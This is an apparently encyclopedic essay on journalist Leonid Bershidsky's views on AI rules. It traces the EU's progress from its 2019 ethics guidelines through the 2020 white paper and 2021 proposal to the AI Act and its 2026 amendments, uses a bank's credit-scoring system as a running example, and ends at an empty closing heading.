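# Leonid Bershidsky on AI regulation and the European Union's early proposals

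## Bershidsky and the three European texts

Leonid Bershidsky is a Russian journalist and media executive who was Bloomberg Opinion's Europe columnist while the European Union drew up its first rules for artificial intelligence (AI). In Russia he was the founding editor of Vedomosti, a business daily run jointly by the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. He was also the first publisher of the Russian edition of Forbes and founded the opinion website Slon.ru, according to his author page at the Kyiv Post. He emigrated to Germany in 2014. Bloomberg described his beat as "European politics and business" in the note under his *Trump’s Leadership Isn’t Just About Tantrums* (2018). He later joined Bloomberg's news automation team, where his job now is to deploy AI in the newsroom and free journalists from routine work, according to Meduza's *Leonid Bershidsky is putting AI into Bloomberg’s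 newsroom*.

Bershidsky set out his views on AI rules in a May 2019 column about principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, not about the EU's proposals. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, was working on the same problem. Between 2019 and 2021 it moved from voluntary ethics guidelines to a white paper of legislative options, and then to a full draft law. A bank that lets software score loan applicants is in a different position under each of the three.

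### The ethics guidelines of April 2019

In June 2018 the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people with backgrounds ranging from computer science and law to business and consumer advocacy. Several governments and institutes had already published lists of ethical principles, and the Commission wanted something that people building AI systems could use. Smuha, the group's coordinator, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that such guidelines are voluntary by nature and that, without practical tools, adherence to them could become an empty public relations exercise. The experts published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

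Their central idea was "trustworthy AI", which has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with the laws already in force. It is ethical. And it is robust, in a social as well as a technical sense, since a system that its makers built with good intentions can still do harm. From EU and international human rights law the experts drew four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from those they derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises:

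- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong;
- privacy and data governance: the data are sound, and only those with a legitimate reason have access to them;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, can trace its decisions, and get explanations suited to them;
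- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the makers avoid unfair bias and keep the system accessible to people with disabilities;
- societal and environmental well-being: the makers consider the effects on society, on other living beings and on future generations;
- accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

An assessment list turned each requirement into questions for developers and for the organisations using their systems. More than 350 organisations tested it in the second half of 2019, and the group issued a final version in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist. Companies did not have to use the list or show their answers to anyone outside.

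A bank with a credit-scoring system could have used the list to ask whether its scores disadvantaged some group, whether its staff could explain a refusal, and where a rejected applicant could complain. It could also have ignored the list, because its binding duties came from older law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a qualified right not to face decisions made by automated processing alone.

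### The white paper of February 2020

Feedback from the test of the assessment list gave the Commission an argument for going further. It showed that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but that in many sectors no law specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied this gap to the black box problem. If neither the authorities nor the person affected can work out how a system reached a decision, they cannot tell whether the decision was legal. In the white paper, which was not legally binding, the Commission concluded that a new law specifically on AI "may be needed" and invited public comment on its options.

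The Commission wanted to confine new duties to high-risk systems, defined as those that met two criteria. First, the system had to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the Commission named healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. Second, the particular use had to be likely to pose significant risks. A flaw in a hospital's appointment software, for example, will not normally hurt anyone badly enough to justify legislation, even though healthcare is a risky sector. To judge the use, regulators could consider whether it had legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, whether it risked death, injury or significant damage, and whether people could reasonably avoid its effects. Recruitment and other decisions affecting workers' rights would count as high-risk in any sector, as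 would remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their physical features, for instance by matching faces on camera to a database.

What would follow for a high-risk system? The Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

- training data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination;
- records of the data, the programming and the training methods, and in some cases the data sets themselves;
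- clear information about what the system can do, its limits and its expected accuracy;
- robustness and accuracy, including reproducible results and resistance to attack;
- human oversight, in a form that suits the use;
- specific rules for particular uses such as remote biometric identification.

Each duty would fall on the developer of a high-risk system or the organisation using it, whichever was better placed to deal with the risk. Companies based outside the EU would also have to comply. Before the system went on the market, it would undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the requirements that could include testing, inspection or certification and might examine the algorithms and training data. A system that kept learning might need repeated checks. For systems that were not high-risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, and any company that chose to use it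 would be bound by its conditions.

In a draft obtained by EURACTIV, the Commission considered prohibiting private and public bodies from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, perhaps three to five years, while it worked out how to assess and manage the risks. A ban could have upset Germany's plan to install the technology at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*. The drafters do not seem to have been keen on the idea. They wrote that it would be "preferable to focus at this stage on full implementation" of the GDPR, as quoted in Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*, and the package they thought most likely left out the option dealing with facial recognition. The moratorium was gone from a version dated 21 January 2020, according to Agence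 Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. In the published paper, the Commission instead promised a broad European debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify such use in public places.

The white paper leaves unclear whether the new rules would cover the bank. Credit scoring would probably meet the use part of the test, since a refused loan looks like a significant effect on a person. But finance was not among the sectors the Commission named. The bank would have had no new obligations unless lawmakers added finance to the list, or made credit scoring one of the "specific applications affecting consumer rights" that the Commission thought it might treat as high-risk regardless of sector. Still, the Commission evidently had lenders in mind, because it used lending to illustrate human oversight of high-risk systems. An AI system may process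 the rejection of a credit card application, but "human review must be possible afterwards". The Commission was stricter about social security benefits, suggesting that only a human might take the decision to refuse them.

### The 2021 proposal

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission published its draft AI Act, *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*. The draft was written as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It replaced the two-part test with tiers of risk and listed the high-risk uses in an annex, so that a company could look up its product. The examples here come mostly from eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*.

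| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by governments | Prohibition |
| High risk | AI in critical infrastructure | Set requirements and a conformity assessment before sale or use |
| Limited risk | Chatbots | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

The Commission proposed to prohibit four practices. The first two concern manipulation: using techniques that work below a person's awareness, and exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, when either distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The third is social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness over time from their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. The fourth is live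 remote biometric identification by police.

That last prohibition was much narrower than a ban on facial recognition. Under the provisions collected in *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), it applied only to identification carried out in "real-time", in publicly accessible spaces and for law enforcement. "Real-time" means that the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, so the prohibition did not cover police who ran recorded footage through a database the following week. Publicly accessible spaces are physical places such as streets, stations and shops, so the internet was excluded. The prohibition also did not cover a shopping centre scanning faces for its own commercial purposes. Remote identification of these kinds fell into the high-risk tier instead, and data protection law continued to apply.

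Even within those limits, police could use live identification where it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of someone who has committed, or is suspected of, an offence on the list used for the European arrest warrant, provided that the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

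Each use under the exceptions had to be necessary and proportionate, with limits on time, place and the people sought, and the police needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority (Library of Congress, 2021). In a justified emergency, they could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The exceptions would apply only in member states that passed a law granting the police these powers, and each state could grant all, some or none of them.

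High-risk systems fell into two groups. Some were safety components of products that already needed an outside check, such as certain medical devices and machinery. The others were stand-alone systems for uses in the annex, which covered areas including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. The main duties fell on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. It had to:

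- run a risk management process for as long as the system was in use;
- train the system on relevant and representative data;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give users instructions stating the system's accuracy and limits;
- design the system so that a person could understand its output, override it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

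For remote biometric identification, two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Much of this comes from the expert group's 2019 list, now with legal force. The Commission left environmental sustainability, which was also on that list, to voluntary codes of conduct.

The conformity assessment also differs from the one in the white paper, which referred to independent testing centres and outside bodies that member states would designate. Under the draft law, most providers of stand-alone systems would check their own compliance, sign a declaration, add the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods, and enter the system in a public EU database. The main exception was remote biometric identification, where the provider would need an outside assessor only if it had not fully applied official technical standards. AI inside regulated products would go through the checks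 those products already faced.

The highest fines, for prohibited practices and breaches of the rules on training data, were €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. Other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent, and giving the authorities false or misleading information carried fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent. An earlier version had capped fines at 4 percent, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*.

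The annex removed the doubt about the bank by listing systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exemption only for small providers that build one for their own use. The European Commission explained in the preamble that a score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract, and that a system can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A bank that built its own scoring system would therefore be a provider with the full set of duties, and poor training data could expose it to the top rate of fine. Its usual financial supervisor would enforce the rules, and the conformity assessment would form part of existing bank supervision.

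The listed duties helped rejected applicants less than they might appear to. The instructions and explanations were for the "user", which in the draft means the bank. The Commission required that someone at the bank be able to override the score, but the articles of its proposal contain no equivalent to the white paper's line about human review after a refusal. An applicant who wanted a person to review the decision would still have had to rely on the GDPR.

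## Bershidsky's case for transparency and human review

In May 2019 the OECD issued its recommendations on AI, and Bershidsky responded the same week in Bloomberg Opinion's *U.S. and China Go Their Own Ways With AI*. With the U.S. and China heading for a "digital cold war", he asked what democracies should do differently with a technology that both sides have. In theory, he wrote, their policymakers should make sure nobody uses AI to promote intellectual conformity or to persecute minorities and dissidents. He called the OECD's approach "smart", although ethics codes as such did not impress him. Three Chinese researchers had already collected 27 of them on a website, and he found the collection a little eerie, like a data set for training an algorithm to write ethical principles for other algorithms.

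### From three demands to less AI

On Bershidsky's reading, the OECD wants anyone affected by a decision made with the help of AI to know about it, understand how it was made, and be able to appeal. He concluded that companies could no longer use black boxes for decisions that can affect someone's rights. His examples were creditworthiness and police stop-and-frisk searches.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the demand for understanding. A bank could tell applicants that software scores them, and let a loan officer reconsider any refusal from scratch, without anyone knowing how the software works. Bershidsky does not say what counts as understanding, which affects how much the demand rules out. A fairly opaque system might pass if the bank only has to name the two or three factors that weighed most, but most neural networks fail if somebody has to be able to follow the whole calculation.

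Bershidsky also expected governments to act, because countries usually follow OECD recommendations. The futurist Amy Webb had less faith in voluntary principles, saying in Axios' *An international push for AI ethics* (2019) that developers have no incentive to follow them. Bershidsky acknowledged that his next step depends on legislation. He thought that if Western countries wrote the approach into law, with adequate protections, it should make any variation on China's social credit system impossible.

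Bershidsky took his description of the Chinese system from Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, who said its eventual goal is to monitor people and organisations "in order to automatically confront them with the consequences of their actions". If people can demand reasons and appeal, the consequences are no longer automatic. But Bershidsky also reported that the system rarely made decisions by algorithm at the time, with a few exceptions such as credit ratings. He worried about what it might become under a government that cares little about human rights and legal recourse. The safeguards he praised would therefore have had no effect on most of the system at that point, because officials ran it. They would also seem to allow a Western social score that came with clear reasons and an appeals office. The Commission's 2021 proposal to prohibit social scoring by public authorities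 deals with that case more directly, since it would apply however well the authority explained the score.

Bershidsky expected compliance testing to grow into an industry and a branch of regulation. Companies would need "plenty of human employees" to review complaints and report on how adverse decisions were made, and governments would have to hire officials to deal with consumers who still felt wronged. In support, he quoted an OECD passage asking governments to consider controlled environments for testing AI systems. That passage is about helping developers move from research to deployment, so it is weak evidence for a new inspectorate. The right of appeal is a better reason to expect one, because someone would have to handle the appeals.

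### Kratsios's objection

Michael Kratsios, a White House technology policy adviser, spoke in favour of the recommendations at the OECD event but warned that a rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would "only cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments" with different values.

Bershidsky acknowledged that the recommendations Kratsios had just supported would themselves, if implemented, impose "quite a burden" on companies using AI. Each company would have to compare the full cost of AI, including the people needed to explain and review its decisions, with the cost of having people decide in the first place. Some might find human decision-making more effective. He wrote that the West could then end up with less AI than its authoritarian rivals, which "could be a blessing, too".

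A large lender would probably keep its software rather than go back to human decisions. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year (the figures are invented) and a loan officer needs half an hour for each, so human decisions take 5,000 hours. If software refuses 4,000 applicants and each refusal takes 15 minutes to explain, the explanations take 1,000 hours. If one refused applicant in ten appeals and each appeal takes a reviewer two hours, the reviews add 800 hours, and the lender still saves nearly two-thirds of the labour. It breaks even only if half of the refused applicants appeal. Bershidsky's prediction is more plausible for organisations that make few decisions and so cannot spread the cost of compliance testing, or where almost everyone who receives an unfavourable decision appeals.

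The "blessing" is a bold but thinly argued reply to Kratsios. Kratsios was talking about competition between states, and Bershidsky mostly about decisions on individuals. A country can be strict about credit scoring without slowing its drug discovery or weapons research. Bershidsky could have said so, since the duties he describes apply only where a decision can affect someone's rights. Instead he welcomed the prospect of less AI in general without explaining why that would be good. For decisions about people, at least, less AI would be good only if the human decisions that replaced the software were no worse.

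### What the fairness paper proves

For evidence on the quality of decisions, Bershidsky relied only on *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018), a paper by a computer scientist at Cornell and an economist at the University of Chicago. The paper studied how simplifying the rule for ranking applicants affects fairness. As Bershidsky summarised it, the simpler an algorithm's prediction rules, the less fair its decisions, and anyone can improve a simplified model in a way that makes it more equitable. He concluded that the law should stop organisations from delegating final decisions to a simplified model and should provide for transparent human review.

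The paper studies a mathematical model rather than real lenders. Applicants belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, but their features fully determine how good they are as candidates, regardless of group. The better a set of features is, the higher the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people who have it. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells using only some of their features and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency (the average quality of the people accepted) and its equity (the share of those people who are from the disadvantaged group).

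Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each group. Applicants with a strong payment record have a 90 percent chance of repaying and those with a weak record 50 percent, whichever group they belong to. In the advantaged group 80 people have a strong record, and in the disadvantaged group 40. The lender ignores the records and gives everyone the same average score:

(120 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.74

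It has money for 40 loans and draws lots because everyone is tied. On average, 74 percent of its borrowers will repay, and 20 of the 40 will come from the disadvantaged group.

Now the lender ranks the 40 disadvantaged applicants with strong records first. Expected repayment rises to 90 percent, and all 40 loans go to the disadvantaged group. With money for 100 loans, the lender would fill the other 60 places at random from the remaining applicants, who average 70 percent. Repayment would then be 78 percent, compared with 74 percent under the single score, and 62 or 63 borrowers would come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 50. The new rule beats the old one on both measures until there is money to lend to everybody. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule, as they define it, has a more complex alternative that is never worse on either measure and sometimes better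 on both.

Their other main result concerns rules that ignore group membership. If a lender knows each applicant's record, group membership tells it nothing more. Once it discards the records, group membership becomes informative, because advantaged applicants average 82 percent and disadvantaged applicants 66. A lender that cares only about repayment then has a reason to lend to the advantaged group first, which puts a disadvantaged applicant with a strong record behind an advantaged applicant with a weak one.

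With 40 loans to give, the possible rules compare as follows:

| How the lender ranks applicants | Expected repayment | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 74% | 20 of 40 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong records first | 90% | 40 of 40 |
| By group average | 82% | None |
| By payment record alone | 90% | About 13 of 40 |

The last row does not fit Bershidsky's summary. Ranking by payment record is more detailed than giving everyone the same score, yet the disadvantaged group gets fewer loans. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better rule exists for every simple one, but they don't prove that complex rules are fairer in general. In their worked example, at one admission rate, ranking applicants by true quality gives the disadvantaged group a smaller share than a crude rule does. The better rule may also have to use group membership, as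 it does here, which the law sometimes forbids.

### Human review or simpler models?

The result supports human review up to a point. If a refused applicant with a strong record appeals, a loan officer who opens the file can see what the score left out and move the applicant up, much as the improved rule does. The paper has a similar example, in which a college stops reading admissions essays and so harms disadvantaged students who wrote excellent ones. A reviewer who read the essays could correct this. But the reviewer has to use more information than the model did, and review helps only the people who ask for it.

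Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their results to human decisions, to the extent that people think in categories, and suggest that a stereotype is a simplification of the same kind. They also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew significantly where these laws took effect. One of the main interpretations is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race. Withholding a fact seems to have made decisions about real vacancies less fair. A loan officer with five minutes per appeal and a short summary on the screen could easily apply a cruder rule than the software did.

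The paper is harder to reconcile with Bershidsky's demand that people understand the decision. Black boxes are usually complex models, and a common way to make a model understandable is to cut the number of variables. Kleinberg and Mullainathan warn that this amounts to asking an algorithm "to construct stereotypes from the data". A lender that replaced a neural network with a short decision tree, so that applicants could follow it, would be more transparent, but some more complex rule would be both more accurate and more equitable. Bershidsky cited the paper against "a simplified model" in a column aimed at black boxes, and he does not seem to have noticed that the two are nearly opposites.

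Bershidsky may have meant only that every model simplifies the person it scores. This has some merit, because developers routinely limit a model's detail to keep it from fitting quirks in its training data, and the model then treats some different people alike. If so, no score should be final, however complex the model. That is a sensible argument for human review, but it gives no reason to prefer models that people can understand.

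Transparency is also possible without simplification. A bank can keep a complex model and try to explain individual refusals afterwards, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves say that simplification is only one of the standard routes to interpretability. They also leave open whether their results extend to linear models, which add up weighted factors as many credit scorecards do. According to *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Article 22 of the GDPR mainly gives people the right to have a human review an automated decision they challenge, while the regulation does not firmly require an explanation. The theorem gives legislators no reason not to strengthen the right to human review, which they could do without pushing anyone towards a simpler model.

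*Putting on the legal straitjacket in data mining*, a 2016 Gulf News column on the GDPR, makes a better argument for human review, one that needs no theorem. The column appeared under an agency byline, so it cannot be counted as Bershidsky's. Its writer concedes that a human credit officer may be a racist who pretends otherwise, and that software may analyse data better than an unprejudiced person does, but argues that people can challenge a human decision and demand reasons for it, which is harder with a machine. This argument about accountability holds even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model. Bershidsky came near it in 2019 when he asked that those who design the algorithm be held accountable, but he relied mainly on the fairness paper, which cannot support the case for human review.

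### Driverless cars, artists and the servants' quarters

In March 2018, after an accident involving an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, Bershidsky published a column headlined *Ask voters if they want more driverless cars*. He returned to the subject in February 2019 with *Beware of cars with minds of their own*, which TechCentral also carried. None of his columns that the Japan Times listed between November 2018 and September 2019 is about the EU's ethics guidelines, and there is no known signed column of his on the white paper or the 2021 proposal.

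In the later column, Bershidsky drew on a model by Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz. After a driverless car drops its owner in the city centre, the cheapest way for it to wait is often to keep driving slowly instead of parking. In San Francisco, this would cost as little as $0.29 an hour in a traffic jam that the car itself helped create. Millard-Ball calculated that cruising would be the most cost-effective option for 40 percent of trips downtown, and that fewer than 4,000 such cars could slow traffic on certain streets to about 1.6 kilometres an hour. Bershidsky proposed leaving people more in charge, for instance by allowing only public buses and minivans in their own lanes to drive themselves.

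Explanations and appeals would not solve this problem. The reasoning is easy to follow (cruising costs less than parking), and the other drivers stuck in the jam have no decision to appeal against. So three months before the OECD column, Bershidsky had already favoured limiting where machines may act at all instead. The prohibitions in the 2021 proposal are closer to that than the OECD's principles are, though this is an inference, not a comparison he made.

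By January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Bershidsky's tone on regulation had changed. Text and image generators were threatening the income of writers and illustrators, including himself, his wife and his older daughter, but he wrote in the Taipei Times that it was "pointless to demand more regulation, more copyright protection, tougher policing of the content". He called relying on such measures a "cop-out". He argued that artists have always copied one another, so anyone who believes in freedom of expression should allow robots whatever they allow humans. Because a model is only as good as its training data, he thought truly original people could stay ahead of it. He also thought people of modest talent should admit that they may be in the wrong job.

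This does not flatly contradict the 2019 column. A loan applicant cannot avoid the bank's score and needs someone to hear a complaint, whereas an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has lost to a competitor. But that distinction does not address the artists' anger that developers had trained their models on people's work without respecting copyright, which is also a right. Bershidsky found the indignation "endearingly human" but did not explain why artists should go without the kind of notice and recourse he had wanted for borrowers. In 2019 he had also been willing to see companies return to human labour, but in 2023 he told people whom software could replace to do their best to join the winning side.

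Bershidsky's most recent remarks come from an interview with the journalist Elizaveta Osetinskaya, which Meduza excerpted in August 2026. Bershidsky, whose job is now to deploy AI, expressed "enormous respect" for efforts to build more advanced models and said that "you can't halt progress by force". He also said he was trying to make sure AI knows its place, which is "in the servants' quarters". He argued that people will always have to supply the ideas behind trading in financial markets, because every market rests on greed and fear and he doubts that models can fully satisfy either.

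Very little of this conflicts with Bershidsky's position in 2019. The rules he welcomed then were about using AI to make decisions about people, not about stopping research, and treating AI as a servant still leaves the final word to people. But in the published excerpts he no longer looks to the law to keep people in charge. He speaks of doing his own part, and of a human world whose inhabitants will not "bow out willingly". That may be true of traders and editors, who have some power to refuse. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software has much less, and in 2019 Bershidsky wanted such people to have a right of appeal.

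## Whether the European rules could work

The right of appeal that Bershidsky wanted would do little good if companies could not afford to honour it, or if the most dangerous uses of AI fell outside it. Some critics of the EU's texts thought the rules would cost so much that Europe would fall behind, while others thought they would hardly restrain anyone.

### The case that Europe would fall behind

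In the summer of 2019, politicians in Brussels were describing ethical AI as a competitive advantage. Daniel Castro, in *Europe will be left behind if it focuses on ethics*, called this "a delusion built on three fallacies". Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Its survey found that only 19 percent of Americans would pay more for a smart toaster certified as "ethical by design". He also pointed out that the U.S. and China had ethical principles of their own, and that Europe had no lead in the field. At the main 2018 research conference on algorithmic fairness, held in Stockholm, 5 percent of the authors were European and 85 percent were American.

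The toaster survey is weak evidence against legal protection. Unlike a shopper buying a toaster, a loan applicant does not choose the bank's scoring software, so the market gives the bank little reason to treat applicants well. Castro is more persuasive on accuracy. He thought most patients care more about whether a diagnosis is right than whether the system can explain it, and he feared that Europe would put research on explainable algorithms ahead of research on accurate ones. This directly challenges Bershidsky's demand for understanding, because if a hospital had to replace an accurate but opaque system with a less accurate one that doctors could follow, some patients' health would suffer.

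Later critics were able to assess an enacted law. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) complained of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and called the EU's amendments of that year "more cosmetic than real". EU lawmakers conceded part of this criticism in the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected". However, the preamble attributes that burden to late technical standards and slow national authorities, not to the duties themselves.

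### The case that the rules were too weak

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the High-Level Expert Group. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their candidates included citizen scoring, automatic facial recognition, research on autonomous weapons, and AI that hides what it is. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, published in English by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, industry representatives then pushed to have the term removed. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" remained in the final guidelines. Of the group's 52 experts, 26 came from companies or their lobby associations and four were specialists in ethics.

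Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for companies prolonging an ethical debate to delay laws. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm" but also the best in the world on the subject. His deeper objection was to the idea of trustworthy AI. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that a government that behaves unethically will do so more effectively with robust technology.

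The 2021 proposal brought back some of the red lines as prohibitions. In *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states*, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the admission that some uses are too harmful to allow but found the prohibitions weak. The ban on live facial recognition had wide exceptions and did not apply to companies. Most developers of high-risk systems would assess themselves, and the duties fell mainly on them rather than on the public bodies that would use the systems on migrants or suspects.

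In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities went further and called for a general ban on automated recognition of faces, voices, gait and other human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context", as Meyer (2021) reported in *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*. They argued that such systems mean "the end of anonymity in those places". AlgorithmWatch agreed that some of these uses can never be compatible with fundamental rights. Better software would not answer the objection about anonymity, because more accurate recognition would leave people less anonymous.

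Lionel Laurent, Bershidsky's colleague at Bloomberg Opinion, had sympathy for both camps. In a 2019 column carried by BloombergQuint, he wanted "clearer and tougher curbs from Brussels" on facial recognition. By June 2023, Laurent feared the coming law might be strict enough to hold back innovation and still fail to prevent nasty surprises. Like Bershidsky, he wanted to open up opaque systems. But he saw lost innovation as a drawback, whereas Bershidsky had thought less AI could be a blessing.

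### What applies now

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that Raposo criticised. The timetable below follows the European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Start date | Rules | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight prohibitions, including social scoring and live biometric identification by police | None |
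| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots; most penalties | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of AI that generates sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Added |
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, education and biometrics | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
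| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

As of December 2026, a bank that scores loan applicants is not yet subject to any of the high-risk duties. The duties were delayed partly because companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following official technical standards, which were not ready. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

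### Do the costs deter useful AI?

Bershidsky expected some companies to return to human decisions once they had to explain and review what their software did. This suggests he would not count every abandoned AI project as a loss. His view would probably depend on whether the company had planned to use AI to check parts on an assembly line or to reject job applicants.

EU businesses took up AI quickly while the EU was preparing its rules. The share of companies using it rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. In Germany, the share rose from 26 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it reached 55 percent in 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial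 intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so these figures don't show that they are harmless. At most the figures suggest that the prospect of the rules has not stopped companies from adopting AI. In 2025 the share ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to 5.2 percent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Both countries have the same AI Act, so EU law can't explain gaps like this one, but it could still be reducing adoption in every member country by a similar amount.

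Surveys of companies that do not use AI are more informative, though the results depend heavily on which companies the percentages cover. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 7.5 percent of all companies with 50 to 249 employees named unclear legal consequences as a barrier in 2025, compared with 10.5 percent for lack of expertise and 5.7 percent for cost. Most companies either use AI already or have never considered it, which keeps these percentages low. Among those that considered AI and decided against it, 53.6 percent cited unclear legal consequences and 70.3 percent a lack of expertise, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI). The law is therefore a serious concern for companies close to adopting AI, but the survey did not specify which law, and they could have meant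 copyright or data protection as easily as the AI Act.

There are few solid estimates of the cost of compliance. Laurent mentioned $3 billion in upfront costs and thought that large American firms would be best placed to bear them. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Simon Grimm said that the GDPR cost companies between $1.7 million and $70 million each, and thought similar costs plausible under the AI Act. This comparison probably overstates the total, because the GDPR covers almost any company that holds personal data, while the AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to certain uses.

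Small companies have more reason to worry, because much of the paperwork costs the same however many customers a company has. They already use AI much less than large companies do. In Latvia, 15 percent of small companies used it in 2026, compared with 63 percent of large ones, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). The high-risk duties cannot have caused that gap, but they could widen it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the 2026 amendments extend some of the relief for small firms, including simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones.

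Laurent's example of a product withheld from Europe was Google's chatbot Bard, which was still unavailable in the EU in June 2023. The AI Act was not yet law, so it could not have required the delay, and Google launched Bard there the following month. Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT earlier that year under the GDPR. Both cases are better evidence about data protection law, or about caution in general, than about the burden of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

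*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, gives some support to Bershidsky's side. It found that AI use was associated with higher labour productivity, especially for image recognition, process automation, and marketing and sales. This is only a correlation, and productive firms may simply adopt more AI. Many of these uses, such as a camera that spots faulty parts or a program that drafts advertisements, are not high-risk, so the EU could be strict about credit scoring and recruitment without giving up much of this gain, provided that companies can tell which rules apply to them.

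The AI Act largely kept the duties in the 2021 proposal, but it changed the fines and added a right to an explanation. The maximum fine rose from 6 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but that rate now applies only to prohibited practices, and breaches of most high-risk duties carry a maximum of 3 percent. Under Article 86, anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask the organisation using a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what Bershidsky asked for in 2019. A rejected loan applicant could use this right against a bank, though not while the rules for such systems are postponed.

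The postponement at least allows a proper test. Researchers could measure how many lenders, recruiters and schools use AI before and after December 2027, and compare the change with that in uses the high-risk rules do not cover and in similar countries outside the EU. They would also have to check the human decisions that replaced the software's. If small lenders gave up their models and then made worse decisions, that would prove Castro's side right. If the abandoned systems had been no better than a loan officer, Bershidsky's "blessing" would look less rash.

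### Can a list of uses keep up?

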